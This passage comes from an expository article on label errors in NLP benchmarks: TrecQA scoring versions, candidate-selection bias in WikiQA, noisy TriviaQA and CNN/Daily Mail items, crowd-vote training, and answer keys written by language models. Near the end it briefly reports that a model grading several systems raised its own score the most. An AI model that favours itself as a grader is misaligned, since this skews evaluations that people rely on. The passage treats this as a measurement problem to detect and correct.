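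Rao, He and Lin pointed out in 2016 that scores on the raw and clean versions are not comparable, according to ACL Wiki's *Question Answering (State of the art)*, a community list of results. For example, the Multi-Perspective CNN scored a MAP of 0.762 on the raw version and 0.777 on the clean one. The newer L.D.C. model scored 0.771 on the clean version, which is higher than the older system's raw score but lower than its clean score.

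The removed questions can't affect the order of two systems scored on the same version. If every candidate is correct, any ranking has an average precision of 1, and if none is correct, any ranking scores 0. So every system gets the same fixed amount from these questions. If *s* is the number of removed questions with only correct candidates, then

$$\text{MAP}_{\text{raw}} = \frac{68 \times \text{MAP}_{\text{clean}} + s}{100}$$

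The Multi-Perspective CNN's two scores give an *s* of about 23, and the scores of Rao, He and Lin's own system (0.780 raw and 0.801 clean) give 23.5. That leaves eight or nine questions with no correct candidate, so a perfect system would score about 0.92 on the raw version.

But ACL Wiki lists a 2020 system with 0.950 on the raw version and 0.936 on the clean one. These scores would make sense if its scoring program left out the questions with no correct candidate, because (0.936 × 68 + 24)/92 is 0.953. So two scores on the raw version may not be comparable either, and part of the apparent progress in that column may come from a change in scoring.

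Castorini's *NCE-CNN-Torch*, the code page for the 2016 paper, shows another source of error. It gives scores for the Multi-Perspective CNN and three variants trained in a new way, each with a different method of choosing wrong answers for training.

| System | MAP, raw | MAP, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Perspective CNN | 0.762 | 0.777 |
| New training, random wrong answers | 0.765 | 0.768 |
| New training, hardest wrong answers | 0.780 | 0.801 |
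| New training, a mixture | 0.763 | 0.798 |

The variant with random wrong answers beats both the original network and the mixture on the raw version but trails both on the clean version. Removing questions can't have reversed this order, so the models must have been different, probably because the researchers trained or tuned them separately for each version. By the formula above, the mixture's 3-point lead on the clean version should shrink to 2 points on the raw one, but there it trails by 0.2. Repeating the training can therefore change the gap between two designs by about two points, and Zhang and colleagues put the whole improvement between the 2015 and 2016 systems at less than two points.

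### How the choice of candidates favors some systems

A benchmark can also favor one kind of system even when all its labels are right. TrecQA's builders included a sentence as a candidate for a test question only if it shared at least one content word with the question. Yang and colleagues, who built WikiQA, used every sentence in the summary of a Wikipedia page. To see whether this difference mattered, they ran the same seven systems on both datasets.

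| System | MAP, TREC-based data | MAP, WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical model | 0.695 | 0.599 |
| Neural network plus word counts | 0.695 | 0.652 |
| Paragraph vectors plus word counts | 0.676 | 0.598 |
| Weighted word count | 0.610 | 0.510 |
| Word count | 0.592 | 0.489 |
| Neural network | 0.559 | 0.619 |
| Paragraph vectors | 0.521 | 0.511 |

The lexical model compares the words of the question and the sentence, including synonyms and other related words. The neural network and the paragraph vectors turn each whole text into a vector and compare the vectors. On the TREC-based data, the lexical model leads the plain neural network by almost 14 points, and even counting shared words beats the network. On WikiQA, the network leads the lexical model by 2 points. Seven of the 21 pairs of systems change order between the two datasets, so Kendall's tau is only 0.33.

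Worker error can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about how the Seminole war ended, where the answer is that the Spanish Crown ceded the colony to United States rule. The question and answer share no content words, so the answer sentence would never have become a candidate in the TREC-based data, and no worker would have labeled it, however many votes each candidate received. In WikiQA, 20.3% of the answer sentences share no content words with their question. A program that counts shared words gives all of these a score of zero, so the rule for choosing candidates in the TREC-based data removed the answers on which such programs do worst.

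The datasets also differ in the share of questions that ask for a description or a definition, which is 36% in WikiQA and 7% in the TREC-based data. The neural network had only 94 training questions on the TREC-based data and more than 2,000 on WikiQA, but the amount of training data is probably not the main reason. Another implementation of the same design, the 2014 network in the first table above, reached only 0.569 with 1,229 automatically labeled questions.

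### Checking reading tests that a program built

Some benchmarks also use automatic labels for testing. TriviaQA has 95,000 questions and answers from trivia websites, paired with documents that a program collected separately. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017) reports that an answer has 16 alternative names on average and appears almost 15 times in a document. In the full development and test sets, the answer string always occurs in the document, but the document may not contain the evidence for it. The builders therefore provide a smaller, verified subset, where annotators confirmed that the document supports the answer.

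In the full test set, the trivia answer is usually right, but the document may not support it. A system can get credit for picking the right name from a document that doesn't answer the question, perhaps because the document mentions only one person who fits. A score on the full set therefore reflects guessing and prior knowledge as well as reading, while the verified subset measures reading more directly.

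In training, the repeated strings are a bigger problem. If a program marks all 15 occurrences of a name as correct and only one of them supports the answer, 14 of the labels are false. The training program can avoid this by rewarding the system for the total probability it gives to all the occurrences, so that the system can learn which one to prefer.

In the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, a program wrote the questions too. It removed one name from a sentence in a news article's summary and asked for the missing name. It also replaced all the names in the article with numbered markers, so that systems could not use what they already knew about the people. To do this, the program had to work out which mentions referred to the same person or place, and it made mistakes.

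*A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016) reports a manual check of 100 randomly chosen CNN questions. Eight had serious errors in matching names, and another 17 were ambiguous or so hard that the researchers thought people could not answer them with confidence. The paper concludes that these 25 questions would make it hard for a system to score much above 75%.

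This estimate comes from a sample of 100, so the true share of such questions could be anywhere from about 17% to 35%. A system can also exceed the estimate. The paper's own two systems got 6 and 4 of the 25 right, so a system that was equally lucky and answered every sound question correctly would score between 79% and 81%.

*Natural Language Comprehension with the EpiReader* (2016) reports a score of 74.0% on the CNN test set, which seems close to the limit. It also points out that a good system can do better than chance on the doubtful questions, for instance by raising its success rate on them from one in ten to one in three. That would add almost 6 points to its total score, so two systems that answer every sound question correctly could differ by that much because one guesses better on the doubtful ones. If EpiReader got as many of the doubtful questions right as the other two systems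 did, it answered between 91% and 93% of the sound ones correctly, so its score doesn't mean that it had mastered them.

### One label, all the labels or the majority's label

When people do label training data and several workers judge the same example, the builder has to decide how to use their votes. Abad and Moschitti compared training on majority votes with training on weighted examples. They first weighted each example by its margin, so a passage with a 5–0 vote counted five times as much as one with a 3–2 vote. This raised MRR from 57.8% to 58.7%. They then multiplied each vote by three measures of the worker: the platform's trust score, the number of passages the worker had judged, and how often the worker agreed with the majority. That raised MRR to 59.2%. Most of the gain came from keeping the vote count, which requires no extra labeling.

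Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, explain why this should help. In their model, *m* workers label each of *n* examples, and the probability that a worker says yes depends on the example's features *x* through a fixed curve σ:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma(\theta^{*} \cdot x)$$

Training aims to recover the direction of θ\*, the vector that describes the true boundary between yes and no. One method trains on all *nm* labels separately, so a 3–2 vote becomes three yes labels and two no labels. The other trains on one majority label per example. The table shows the approximate error, measured as the variance of the estimated direction, leaving out constants. The last column shows this error for a fixed total of *k* = *nm* labels.

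| Training labels | Assumed curve | Error | Error with *k* labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | Right | 1/(*nm*) | 1/*k* |
| All labels | Wrong | 1/*n* | *m*/*k* |
| Majority | Right or wrong | 1/(*n*√*m*) | √*m*/*k* |

If the assumed curve matches how workers behave, training on all the labels is better. With nine workers per example, it reduces the error about ninefold, while majority voting reduces it only about threefold because it discards how close the vote was. But if the curve assumes nobody mislabels an obvious example, and real workers sometimes click the wrong box, adding workers no longer helps training on all the labels, while majority voting still improves at its slower rate. Cheng and colleagues therefore see a practical case for cleaning the labels when nobody can model the workers' uncertainty correctly.

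Majority labels also make a system overconfident about what people think. If 70% of workers would say yes to an example, a majority of five says yes 84% of the time, and the system learns the higher figure. In experiments on two real datasets and a partly synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues found that training on all the labels gave more accurate classifiers and better probability estimates than training on majority labels.

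The last column of the table shows that if examples are free, buying several votes per example never reduces the error with either method, and increases it with majority labels. This resembles Dorner and Hardt's theorem about test sets, although it is only a rough calculation from a simplified model. In practice the better choice also depends on the workers' accuracy, the size of the budget and the flexibility of the classifier. A flexible classifier can memorise individual wrong labels, so it has more to gain from clean ones. The calculation also assumes that all the workers share the same true boundary and make independent errors. If the same examples mislead most of them, both methods learn the mistake.

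### Labels from language models

Replacing the string-matching rule with a language model can avoid the "Denmark" error, since the model can distinguish a birthplace from a place of publication. But the model's mistakes are harder to detect because they look like reasonable answers.

Cleaning usually removes only visible faults. For example, *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of multiple-choice questions mined from discussions among experts. Its builders removed duplicates, more than 180 items without a clear answer, and questions that were vague or off-topic. None of these filters would catch a clear answer that is wrong. The builders split the remaining 3,332 questions into 2,671 for training and 661 for testing, so any systematic mistake in the mining probably affects both.

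Comparing two models' labels finds only the mistakes they don't share. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), two automatic judges graded 4,536 answers and agreed exactly on 82% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.726. Two human raters then judged 120 of the answers on which the judges had agreed, without seeing the judges' verdicts. This sample can reveal shared mistakes, but it includes none of the roughly 800 answers on which the judges differed, so it can't show which judge was right about those.

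Shared mistakes matter most when a model writes the answer key and its relatives then take the test. Suppose a system's true accuracy on *n* questions is *p*. It loses a point on each question where it is right and the key is wrong, and gains a point on each question where it repeats the key's mistake. If there are *c* questions of the first kind and *r* of the second, its measured accuracy is

$$m = p + \frac{r-c}{n}$$

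Suppose a language model writes the answer key for 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. Scored against this key, the model itself would get 100%. System U is unrelated to the model and has a true accuracy of 87%. On the 100 questions with a wrong key, it is right on 87 and repeats the key's mistake on about 4, so it scores 78.7%. System R comes from the same company as the model and has a true accuracy of 85%. If it repeats 60 of the key's mistakes and is right on 30 of those 100 questions, it scores 88.0%. Even if it repeats only 18 of the mistakes and is right on 80, it scores 78.8%, which is still above U.

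The evidence from earlier sections suggests that such an advantage exists but is much smaller than in this example. For instance, when GPT-5.6-Sol graded four models including itself, it raised its own score the most, but the ranking didn't change.

In the word-sense review and the review by Nahum and colleagues, models only flagged labels, and people made the final decision on each one. This human check limits how far a model can shift the answer key towards its own answers, and it is missing when a model writes the key alone. A benchmark builder who has to use such a key can have models from several companies each write one, then compare how the systems rank under each key. If a system leads only under the key from its own company's model, its lead probably comes from mistakes the two share.
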